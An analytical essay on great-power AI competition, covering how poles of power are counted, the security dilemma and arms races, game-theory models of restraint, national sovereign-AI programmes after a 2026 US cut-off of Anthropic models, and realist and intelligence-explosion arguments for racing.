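# AI competition among the great powers in a multipolar world: arms race or cooperation

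## Poles of power, arms races and the security dilemma

In the great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI), the strongest states are trying to lead in building and using computer systems that do work that once required human thought. The United States and China are the main competitors, and each regards the other as its chief rival. Journalists and officials have called their contest a race, an arms race and a cold war. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the last label to an October 2018 article in the magazine Wired. The question is whether rivalry among states that answer to no common authority has to become an arms race, or whether the rivals have enough reason and means to hold back. The number of states involved complicates this question. Many observers think that power is now spread across several countries rather than held by the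 United States alone, and that spread may push governments into AI programmes they would otherwise have left to others.

The great powers compete over more than AI models themselves. The most visible contest is the race to train the best general models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Training and running them takes processing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It also takes skilled people. In 2019 Chinese universities awarded 49,498 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and American universities awarded 33,759. Countries must also put their models to use, since they gain little from models their firms and armed forces ignore. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) distinguishes between civilian and advanced military AI. Civilian AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every part of the economy, and many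 countries compete in it. Advanced military AI needs so much data, computing and integration between armed services that the United States and China are nearly alone in the field. Both countries still depend on much smaller players. Firms in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

### How many poles there are

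A pole is a state strong enough that every other major state must plan around it. A system with one pole is unipolar, as in the years of American dominance after the Soviet collapse in 1991. A system with two is bipolar, as in the Cold War, and a system with three or more is multipolar, as in Europe before 1914. "Great power" is a looser term for a state with the military and economic means to contend with the strongest, and most writers today apply it to the United States, China and Russia. Middle powers, such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, have real influence but cannot match the great powers alone.

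Counting poles requires measuring power, and scholars have never agreed on how to do that. Some use a numerical threshold, so that a system is unipolar if one state holds half of the world's "power resources" and bipolar if two states together hold half. This still requires deciding which resources to count. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentions three studies of 1919, of which one found a unipolar system, one a balanced multipolar system, and one an unbalanced multipolar system, in which a few states are clearly ahead of the other poles. The best-known index combines six indicators of population, economy and armed forces, including steel production. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, points out in *Back to Bipolarity* that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on this index in the 1970s, just as it was falling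 behind the technological frontier.

Other scholars prefer simpler measures. Barry Posen judges military reach by whether a state can use the sea, air and space freely and deny them to its enemies, so he looks at aircraft carriers, submarines, satellites and overseas bases. Scholars usually measure economic size by gross domestic product (GDP), but this overstates the power of poor, populous countries, which spend much of their output on feeding and policing their own people. Michael Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Technology is the hardest to measure, and analysts resort to patents, citations or lists of leading firms.

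With this much freedom in the measuring, three readings of the present system are in circulation.

C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar of international relations, argues in *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026) that the world is still unipolar. By his definition, a pole must project force worldwide, stay ahead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, supply public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. Only the United States does all this, with an economy of $30 trillion and defence spending of around $1 trillion in 2025, more than the next several powers combined. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, but China lacks the bases and alliances to fight far from home, and few international transactions use its currency. Russia has fallen far behind in AI. India's GDP per head is under $3,000, against about $85,000 in the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth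 had already argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the United States remains safely on top, though less dominant than twenty years earlier. Joshua Shifrinson replied in *The End of the American Era* that their own indicators suggest the opposite.

Mohan's essay also contains the best evidence against its own argument. When the United States imposed tariffs on nearly everyone in April 2025, China alone retaliated, by restricting exports of the rare-earth elements that American manufacturers need, and the United States agreed to negotiate. China may fail Mohan's six-part test, but other states must still take this kind of power into account when they plan.

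Lind, who sees the system as bipolar, bases her definition of a great power on history rather than on a list of requirements like Mohan's. She took the great powers that historians and political scientists agree on for the years 1820 to 1990 and compared each, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time. She calls the middle half of the results the normal range for a great power. GDP per head alone was useless for identifying great powers, since many small rich countries score as high. The other measures separated great powers from the rest fairly well.

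| Percent of the leading state's figure | Normal range for great powers | Median | Soviet Union at its peak | China today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 44 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 100 | 32 |

The historical columns show that challengers have seldom been equals. The Soviet Union kept the United States occupied for four decades with a GDP well under half the American level (Lind's article gives 44 percent in one place and 37 in another). China falls short of the Soviet Union only in military spending, and it has room to spend far more, since it devotes about 2 percent of GDP to defence, compared with 12 to 14 percent for the Soviet Union.

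The 130 percent figure adjusts for lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, China's GDP is two-thirds of America's, as Mohan reports. That is still above the top of the normal range, so Lind's conclusion does not depend on the adjustment. In a later essay, *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind (2025) grants that middle powers doubled their share of world GDP between 1990 and 2022, from about 15 to about 30 percent, and their share of military spending from about 7 to about 15 percent. None of them passes both her economic and her military thresholds. Her argument about Russia, that a real great power would have beaten Ukraine, is weaker, because the United States left Afghanistan to the Taliban and is still considered a great power.

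In their Stimson Center paper, Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper treat the growth of the middle powers as the main fact about the emerging system, which they call "unbalanced multipolarity". The United States and China come first, but Japan, Britain, Germany, India, Turkey and France also count. In 1950 the American and communist camps together produced 88 percent of world GDP; the same groups of countries now produce 57 percent. Nonaligned countries' share of world defence spending has risen from about 1 percent in the 1960s to 15 percent. According to *Power without Ideology*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter, the American share of world GDP, adjusted for prices, fell from 21.6 to 14.6 percent between 1980 and 2025, while China's rose from 2.1 to 19.6 percent and India's from 2.7 to 8.2 percent.

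American officials have partly adopted this language. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called unipolarity "an anomaly" soon after taking office in 2025. In *The Unipolar Delusion*, Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) complain that Washington still acts as if unipolarity had never ended. Mohan thinks the new vocabulary is mostly an excuse to use American power without the old responsibilities.

Much of this disagreement is about the threshold for counting a state as a pole. All three camps put the United States and China ahead of everyone else and accept that other states have more weight than they had in 1990. Lind's approach seems the most useful for analyzing rivalry, because its criterion is whether a state can sustain a dangerous competition, which does not require parity. But a threshold based on GDP and military budgets will miss a country like Taiwan, whose importance to AI has little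 to do with either. The number of poles also matters for the prospects of restraint, though scholars disagree about whether several poles are more or less stable than two.

### The security dilemma

However many poles there are, no authority stands above them to enforce promises. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz argued that under these conditions a group that fears attack gathers power to protect itself, which makes other groups less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely secure, groups keep gathering power. Herz called this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the definition most scholars now use, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less so.

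Two states that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. The first buys missiles to deter an attack. The second can count the missiles, but it can't be sure what the first state's leaders intend, or whether they will still be in office in five years, so it buys missiles of its own. The first state's generals know that their purchase was defensive and find it hard to believe that anyone could honestly have thought otherwise. They conclude that the second state must have hostile plans, and they buy more. Both states are now poorer, and each has more reason to fear the other than it had at the start. Jervis called this the spiral model. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) stresses that the spiral has a rational foundation, so the people in it need not be paranoid or stupid.

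The security dilemma model describes states that seek security, a limit that arguments about AI often overlook. If one state wants to dominate its rival, the rival's fear is justified, and restraint by the rival rewards the aggressor. Two people can therefore agree on how the dilemma works and still give opposite advice about China or the United States, because they disagree about what that country's government wants.

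Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This depends partly on cost, meaning whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. It also depends on timing, because striking first brings a large gain with some weapons and none with others. When defence is cheap and striking first gains nothing, two rivals can be safe at the same time.

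The other condition is whether offensive and defensive preparations look different. When they do, what a government builds gives its neighbours some evidence of its intentions. Fortresses suggest defensive aims because they cannot be used to invade, while long-range bombers suggest that the government may intend to attack.

Together, the two conditions produce four possible worlds. The most dangerous is the one where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive preparations look alike, because every state must arm quickly and every state that arms looks like an aggressor. If preparations look alike but defence has the advantage, the dilemma remains but is milder, because a modest response is enough to restore safety. If attack has the advantage but offensive weapons are recognisable, peaceful states at least get a warning and can try to ban those weapons by treaty. States are safest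 where defence has the advantage and defensive preparations are recognisable.

The two are hard to tell apart in AI. He and Heeks collect the reasons from the literature. Most AI advances are dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. They spread through industry and daily life, their future uses are unclear, and they are harder to confine to one place than a missile system. Şahin goes further and says that AI is better understood as a way to make other military systems work faster and together than as a category of weapon. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are being used to design drugs or pick targets. So when a rival builds ten more data centres, a cautious government learns that the rival's capacity has grown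 but almost nothing about its purpose.

Jervis's other condition, the balance between offense and defense, is harder to assess for AI. Better models help both attackers and defenders, and the balance may well shift from one generation of models to the next.

### Arms race and AI race

A security dilemma can produce an arms race, a term political scientists use more narrowly than headlines do. They usually look for four things: at least two states that see each other as adversaries; a build-up of military power, in numbers or in quality; an unusually fast pace; and reciprocity, meaning that each side builds in response to the other. Britain and Germany met all four criteria when they built battleships against each other before 1914. A country that replaces old tanks on schedule does not, and neither does one whose army grows only because its economy has grown. Reciprocity is usually the hardest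 to establish, because generals, shipbuilders and politicians have their own reasons for wanting more weapons and will cite the enemy as justification whatever their motives.

Glaser argues that many past arms races wasted money, soured relations and made war more likely. But he thinks that building up arms can be the right choice for a state that seeks only security, for instance when attack has the advantage or when a new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete.

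An AI race is a competition to lead in AI as a whole, civilian and military, and it may or may not include an arms race. Two countries could compete fiercely to put better models into hospitals and factories without either feeling less safe. The military criterion for an arms race is difficult to apply to a general-purpose technology, because the same chips and often the same models have both civilian and military uses. Scholars also dispute whether the present competition meets the criteria for an arms race.

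The words used to describe AI competition may themselves affect it. After reviewing 62 academic publications, along with policy documents, He and Heeks conclude that "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" differ from "AI race" and "AI competition" mainly because they turn the subject into a matter of national security, where an outside threat justifies exceptional measures. Some critics they review think such talk encourages the militarisation it describes. That is plausible on Herz's logic, since a government that hears its rival speak of an arms race has one more reason to prepare for the worst.

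### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can present this problem in a small table. Suppose that states A and B must each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race, without knowing the other's decision. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only the order in which they rank the outcomes matters. The first table shows the prisoner's dilemma.

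| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would restrain.

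The trust game, which Jervis discusses under its older name of stag hunt, differs in what each state likes best.

| Trust game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, and a state that expects the other to hold back has no reason to race. But neither wants to be the only one holding back. So there are two stable outcomes, in which both hold back or both race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

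If A believes that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is worth more when *p* is above one half. If being left behind would be a disaster rather than a disappointment, and A's payoff for restraining alone is therefore −3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to five-sixths. A government that prefers a mutual halt would then race if it saw even a one-in-five chance that the other side was cheating.

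This logic underlies Jervis's argument that cooperation becomes more likely when states lose less if others exploit their restraint, gain less by exploiting the restraint of others, benefit more from mutual restraint, suffer more from mutual racing, and have reason to expect restraint from each other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, expecting restraint from the other side does not make cooperation more likely. But states interact repeatedly, and fear of later retaliation can make restraint the better choice even when each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

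Which game governments are playing over AI depends on how much their leaders value the outcomes in the two tables. A leader who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will be able to dictate to all the others will assign a high value to racing alone and a very low one to being left behind. A leader who thinks a hurried race could end with a system nobody controls will assign a lower value to racing, whoever wins.

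## Why a world of several powers pushes states to build their own AI

The two games above each have two players, which leaves out most governments. France, India and Japan have little prospect of overtaking the United States or China in AI, yet they spend public money on chips, data centres and language models. Officials call this sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres that a state controls itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such projects, which listed 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026).

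One explanation is that states build their own AI because power has spread. The argument goes as follows:

1. While one power dominated, other states could rely on its technology and its protection.
2. As that power weakens or becomes less reliable, their dependence becomes a weakness that others can exploit.
3. AI matters to both wealth and military strength, so dependence on foreign AI is an especially serious weakness.
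4. Each state that can afford it will therefore build its own AI, or secure a supply that nobody can cut off.

### AI nationalism and strategic autonomy

In June 2018, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would make AI the most important area of government policy. He expected commercial AI to create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up the richest. Military AI, from autonomous weapons to automated hacking, might give supremacy to whoever invested earliest. AI could also speed up science, which Hogarth thought might be the most destabilising effect of all. For example, a country whose AI helped it build the first working fusion reactor would gain an advantage far beyond computing.

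Hogarth ranked the steps governments could take, starting with the most common. The mildest are funding university research and setting standards. Stronger steps include buying shares in AI companies and blocking foreign takeovers, and the strongest is nationalising the companies. He expected governments to move towards the stronger steps. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale, and even whether it should reverse it. He also quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning that countries with no AI giant of their own would become economic dependents of whichever country supplied their software.

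The condition "each state that can afford it" now excludes nearly every state, at least from building the best models. Hogarth thought that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete directly with the leaders, because even the biggest companies spent only hundreds of millions on computing, little beside a government budget. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. Even at the lower rate, costs rise 256-fold in eight years.

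Hogarth's argument starts from what the technology can do, so it would give governments a reason to act even under a single dominant power. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) links state AI efforts to the distribution of power most directly. It argues that the period after the Cold War rested on an assumption that economic integration would reduce rivalry between states, that this assumption has collapsed, and that many governments now regard deep interdependence as a vulnerability.

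Governments have responded by seeking what Ahmed and Chorev call strategic autonomy. For most countries this means becoming less dependent on others, gaining freedom of action and strengthening the domestic sources of competitiveness. Some also hope to become a pole themselves. Ahmed and Chorev expect AI to frustrate the search for autonomy, because using it as a source of national power takes many layers of capability, and even the leading powers depend on others for some of them. They advise governments to build strong national capacity and also to shape arrangements for cooperation.

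Most writers take for granted that AI brings national power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, presents a model of strategic competition in which countries with less control over AI are at a disadvantage, but it assumes that successive generations of AI become an instrument of national power. Governments' belief that AI brings power may be enough to explain what they do. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said in June 2026 that the most capable models, used in drones, drone defences and cybersecurity, now determine who wins and loses wars.

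### From reliance to weakness

European countries relied on the United States more than most. The European Union (EU) depends on outside countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). This dependence was reasonable as long as the United States was both Europe's main supplier and its main protector.

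Doubts about relying on American technology are older than the current talk of multipolarity. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls being acting US secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Obama's assurance that the surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens alarmed people in other countries. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. More recently, American tariffs and threats over Greenland have made allies less sure of the United States. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a growing belief among governments that overreliance on others for AI is a profound vulnerability in a more hostile and transactional world.

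On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain licences before providing its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The administration feared that hostile users would get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that firms and public bodies in allied countries got no notice, and that their contracts gave them no redress.

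The order lasted until 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Other countries could see that the government had put American organizations ahead of them.

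The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe responded by warning that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, gave a similar warning about nations that depend on others for their technology. This is a security dilemma between allies, since the United States acted to make itself safer and left its allies feeling less safe.

The episode also shows that a power can become unreliable without becoming weaker, a distinction the argument lacks. The cut-off worked because American companies had models that few others could match, and because the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. If several countries had offered equally good models, buyers could have switched suppliers within days. In a unipolar world with an erratic dominant power, other states would have at least as strong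 a reason to build their own AI as they do in a multipolar one.

The cut-off fits two explanations equally well. The United States may be erratic because it is declining and no longer has the means to be generous, or it may, in Mohan's view, still be the only pole and have simply dropped its old responsibilities. Its unreliability is therefore a stronger argument for national AI programmes than the number of poles.

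### How much a state can own

The last step of the argument is that states will build or secure AI, which can mean very different things. AI depends on a "stack" of layers, including minerals, energy, chips, data centres, data and models. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from research institutes in Washington and Brussels, concludes that almost no country can control the full stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains that policymakers have no language for "partial sovereignty", although countries build their AI this way.

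Short of full independence, the most ambitious option is to train a model from scratch on foreign chips. A consortium led by SK Telecom, a South Korean company, did this in 2025 with government support. Its model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. South Korea now has a model that no foreign company can withdraw, but it would have to buy more chips to train a much larger successor.

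A cheaper option is to adapt an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. A government can keep running its copy whatever the developer later decides, but it may not get the next version. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* identifies what 25 national model projects were built on, and 14 of them used Llama, from the American company Meta.

Hosting foreign chips at home keeps data inside the country, but the host may not control the machines. Under a 2024 agreement with Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft operates the cloud services and handles compliance. Such a data centre protects the United Arab Emirates (UAE) against foreign interception of its data much better than against a US government decision to cut off its access.

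American suppliers are hard to avoid at any of these levels. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies are involved in roughly half of all the projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer.

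### The programmes compared

The programme budgets in the table are difficult to compare because governments announce grants, targets and private investment in much the same way. The largest example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres announced in January 2025. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the US government as a partner alongside OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, whereas Tanner and colleagues describe Stargate as a private initiative with government support. India's figure for the IndiaAI Mission, which *Sovereign AI* (2025) puts at about $1.14 billion, is closer to an ordinary public budget.

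| Country or bloc | Stated aim | Money | Computing and models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Make American AI the world's "gold standard" (July 2025) | $500 billion for Stargate (January 2025), largely private | Data centres in Texas and other states | Tanner and colleagues; *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* |
| China | Self-reliance; world leadership in AI by 2030 (2017 plan) | $8.2 billion state-backed fund for AI start-ups | National computing network; Huawei chips to replace Nvidia's | Tanner and colleagues; Hogarth |
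| EU | Avoid dependence on others for essential services | €422 billion target over ten years (June 2026) | Three times today's data-centre capacity in five to seven years | Nolan |
| France | Strategic autonomy | Mistral, a private company, in talks to raise $3.5 billion (June 2026) | Three major supercomputers | CNAS; Nolan |
| India | Public infrastructure and models in Indian languages | About $1.14 billion (mission launched in 2024) | 11 projects, including four computing programmes added in early 2026 | *Sovereign AI*; CNAS |
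| UAE | Keep government data at home; an "AI-native" government in Abu Dhabi by 2027 | $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud (November 2025) | More than 4,000 Nvidia chips | CNAS |
| Japan | Domestic computing for research and business | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed spending outside the US and China (June 2026) | A public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0; subsidised private data centres | Tanner and colleagues; CNAS |
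| South Korea | Become one of the top three AI powers | $5.1 billion for a data centre in Ulsan, from SK Group and Amazon (2025) | Five teams building national models | Tanner and colleagues; CNAS |

The United States fits the argument poorly because it isn't trying to reduce its reliance on other countries' AI. Its 2025 plan aims to get allies to build on American technology, and a separate programme promotes exports of complete packages of hardware, models and security. The United States wants other states to accept the dependence they are trying to reduce. But it also worries about its own vulnerabilities, and in early 2026 it announced a $12 billion stockpile of rare-earth minerals.

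China fits this explanation much better. Tanner and colleagues link its push for self-reliance to American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. But China had already set up a fund of 138 billion yuan (about $22 billion) for its chip industry in 2014, so the restrictions intensified an existing policy.

The EU's public target of €422 billion is second in size only to the Americans' private one, but its funding is the least certain. The European Commission has yet to confirm how it will finance the target. Under its proposals, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". An earlier EU plan, from 2025, includes "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips for training the largest models. France and Germany want to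 go further than the Commission, and in November 2025 they announced a joint initiative to develop frontier AI in Europe.

The Gulf states have money and have been willing to share control with American companies. The Abu Dhabi cloud in the table runs on Oracle's systems. Saudi Arabia has created Humain, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund and meant to cover computing, models and applications.

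Russia shows how much a state's ability to build its own AI depends on whether it can afford to. Western sanctions have given Russia about as strong a reason as any state to avoid foreign technology, and it certainly wants to be a pole in a multipolar world. Russian analysts also saw the trend early. The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* dates the turning point to 2018, when politicians and soldiers began to see AI as a force for transforming world affairs. Yet Russia does not appear in Tanner and colleagues' chart of countries that lead in at least one layer of the AI stack.

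### Whether the spread of power is the cause

The date 2018 is awkward for the argument, because the secretary of state did not call unipolarity an anomaly until 2025, and by then many governments had had AI strategies for years. According to Hogarth's chronology, South Korea promised $863 million for AI research in 2016, partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. China published its plan for world leadership in AI in 2017. In the spring of 2018, France promised €1.5 billion over four years and Britain £600 million. By April 2019, Canada and India also had national strategies (New Statesman, 2019).

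A technical breakthrough and the rivalry between the United States and China explain these early programmes well enough. Governments may have noticed power shifting before they had a word for it, since China's rise was already well known in 2017. But that argument is less useful because it is hard to refute.

The later programmes are better evidence than the early ones that a multipolar world pushes states to build their own AI. Early strategies mostly paid for research and institutes, while recent ones buy control over physical infrastructure, which accounted for 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026. The spread of power might explain this change in spending, even if it does not explain why governments became interested in AI.

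CNAS counted one project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, but part of that rise comes from its index covering only projects from 2023 onwards. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is also a confounder, because it showed every government at about the same time that AI had become useful, whatever that government thought of the United States.

States could pursue the same projects for several other reasons, the most ordinary being money. A separate Chatham House analysis describes the approach of Japan, one of the two biggest spenders, as centred on economic advantage and productivity. Governments also fear that their countries will remain only consumers of foreign AI while the profitable industries and jobs go elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) found both economic and geopolitical motives in the national policies it surveyed, and warned that treating AI as strategically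 important helps to justify public spending on it.

States also build their own AI partly for prestige. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) interprets Canada's computing strategy as a signal that the country deserves recognition as a peer in the global market. Tanner and colleagues add that some governments expect a domestic AI industry to give them more influence in international negotiations over AI rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), governments often invoke sovereignty to legitimise public investment without a concrete plan for achieving it. The lack of a plan is consistent with governments making these announcements largely for prestige.

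Technology companies also encourage states to build their own AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, began promoting sovereign AI to investors in late 2023, and his company profits whenever a government decides that it needs its own data centre. Other companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and language models. Governments may have real fears, which make these products easier to sell, but the number of projects is a poor measure of how worried they are because it also reflects the companies' marketing.

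These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about who builds, what they buy and when.

The states most alarmed about dependence are so far not the ones building the most, which is evidence against fear of dependence as the main cause. Europeans have been among the most vocal, first over Greenland and then over Anthropic, but the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of disclosed investment. In the first half of 2026, Europe added 13 projects and the Asia-Pacific region 16. Investment seems to depend more on which states have cash and an electronics industry. The evidence is not decisive, because Japan and South Korea live next to China under American protection and may fear abandonment more than they say in public. CNAS also warns that its totals mix early announcements with money already spent.

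Governments' purchases give more support to the explanation that states build their own AI because they fear being cut off. A government with that fear should accept a worse product in return for control, while one that only wants growth should buy the best product for the price, wherever it comes from. Switzerland trained its model Apertus from scratch, although it falls short of the best foreign systems, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. Models built from scratch now make up about 40 percent of all national model projects, a new high, and CNAS attributes the increase to worries about losing access to foreign providers. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose modestly, from 31 percent in the index's first edition, published in April 2026, to 37 percent in the updated one, whose data run to June, though some of these projects may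 have foreign partners they have not disclosed.

Data on how heavily data centres are used would help to separate these motives from prestige and salesmanship. A data centre bought for security or growth should be busy, while one bought for prestige or because of a persuasive sales pitch may well be half empty. Tanner and colleagues warn of stranded and underused investment. Governments could settle much of the question about motives by publishing how much of their computing capacity is in use.

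The remaining test is whether programmes multiply after export controls or shocks to alliances, especially in the countries those events affect. Half-yearly additions to the CNAS index peaked at 51 projects in the second half of 2025, just after the American tariffs of that spring. That fits this pattern, but AI models also improved a great deal in the same period, which could explain the peak too. The number then fell to 41 in the first half of 2026, despite the dispute over Greenland. The EU's €422 billion package cannot have been a reaction to the Anthropic cut-off, because the Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before the order.

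On this evidence, progress in AI seems to have prompted the national programmes, and doubts about the United States have since changed what governments want from them. The spread of power across several states may have caused those doubts, but the data don't show that it did.

The cut-off offers a cleaner test than anything before it of whether dependence on American models drives these programmes, because it came suddenly and AI did not change much in the 18 days it lasted. It applied to all foreigners, so there is no unaffected group of countries to compare, but some relied on American models far more than others. If dependence does drive the programmes, the heaviest users should have started or enlarged the most projects in the second half of 2026. The CNAS data end in June, too early to show whether they did.

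The first reactions differed. According to the Free Press Journal, India's government asked its policy institute, the Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in its AI strategy and began planning domestically controlled infrastructure. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*).

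## The case that an AI race is unavoidable and should be won

Most governments that build their own AI accept that someone else will build the best models. But the United States and China could each come first, and many American officials think coming second would be a disaster. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

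The reasoning behind such statements combines the security dilemma with the possibility that the first country to build very powerful AI could keep its advantage forever. If so, a country that held back alone would lose permanently. On this reasoning, a race is unavoidable, and governments can decide only how hard to try to win it.

### The realist argument

The claim that states must race comes from offensive realism, which the political scientist John Mearsheimer developed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from the two conditions that drive the security dilemma, the lack of a common authority and uncertainty about intentions. He also assumes that every great power has some means of attacking the others, and that states want to survive and act rationally. He concludes that a great power should gain as large an advantage over its rivals as it can, because only a state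 without equals is really safe. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder summarises the result as a limitless struggle for power.

Jervis thought that two rivals could both be safe when defence was easy, whereas Mearsheimer argues that great powers never feel safe enough to stop arming. Mearsheimer's argument doesn't depend on whether China's government is aggressive, since a hostile government can replace a peaceful one and inherit its weapons.

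Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world unless it had clear nuclear superiority, because armies have great trouble conquering rivals across oceans. Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI in a 2019 book chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. Tinnirello notes the many calls to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, only for the benefit of all humanity, but he also sees a strong likelihood that states will use AI for war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his chapter for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn anarchy among states into a hierarchy. States could then realistically aim for world domination, and would have reason to fear it from rivals.

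Mearsheimer has sometimes told Chinese audiences that conflict with the United States is practically inevitable. Hanania, a former student of his, found this disturbing, because the surest way into an arms race is for both sides to believe they can't avoid one. A realist can fairly answer that rejecting this belief doesn't protect a country whose rival holds it. But that situation is a trust game, where mutual restraint is still possible. The race is unavoidable only if racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

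Offensive realism also implies the same strategy for China as for the United States, so anyone who thinks the United States in particular should win needs a further argument.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, to take over AI research. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that progress would then speed up so much that superintelligence might follow within months or a few years, which he and others call an intelligence explosion. He thinks billions of automated scientists could then make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

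Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find every submarine, and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch. This would be Mearsheimer's exception, though other analysts doubt that AI could achieve it.

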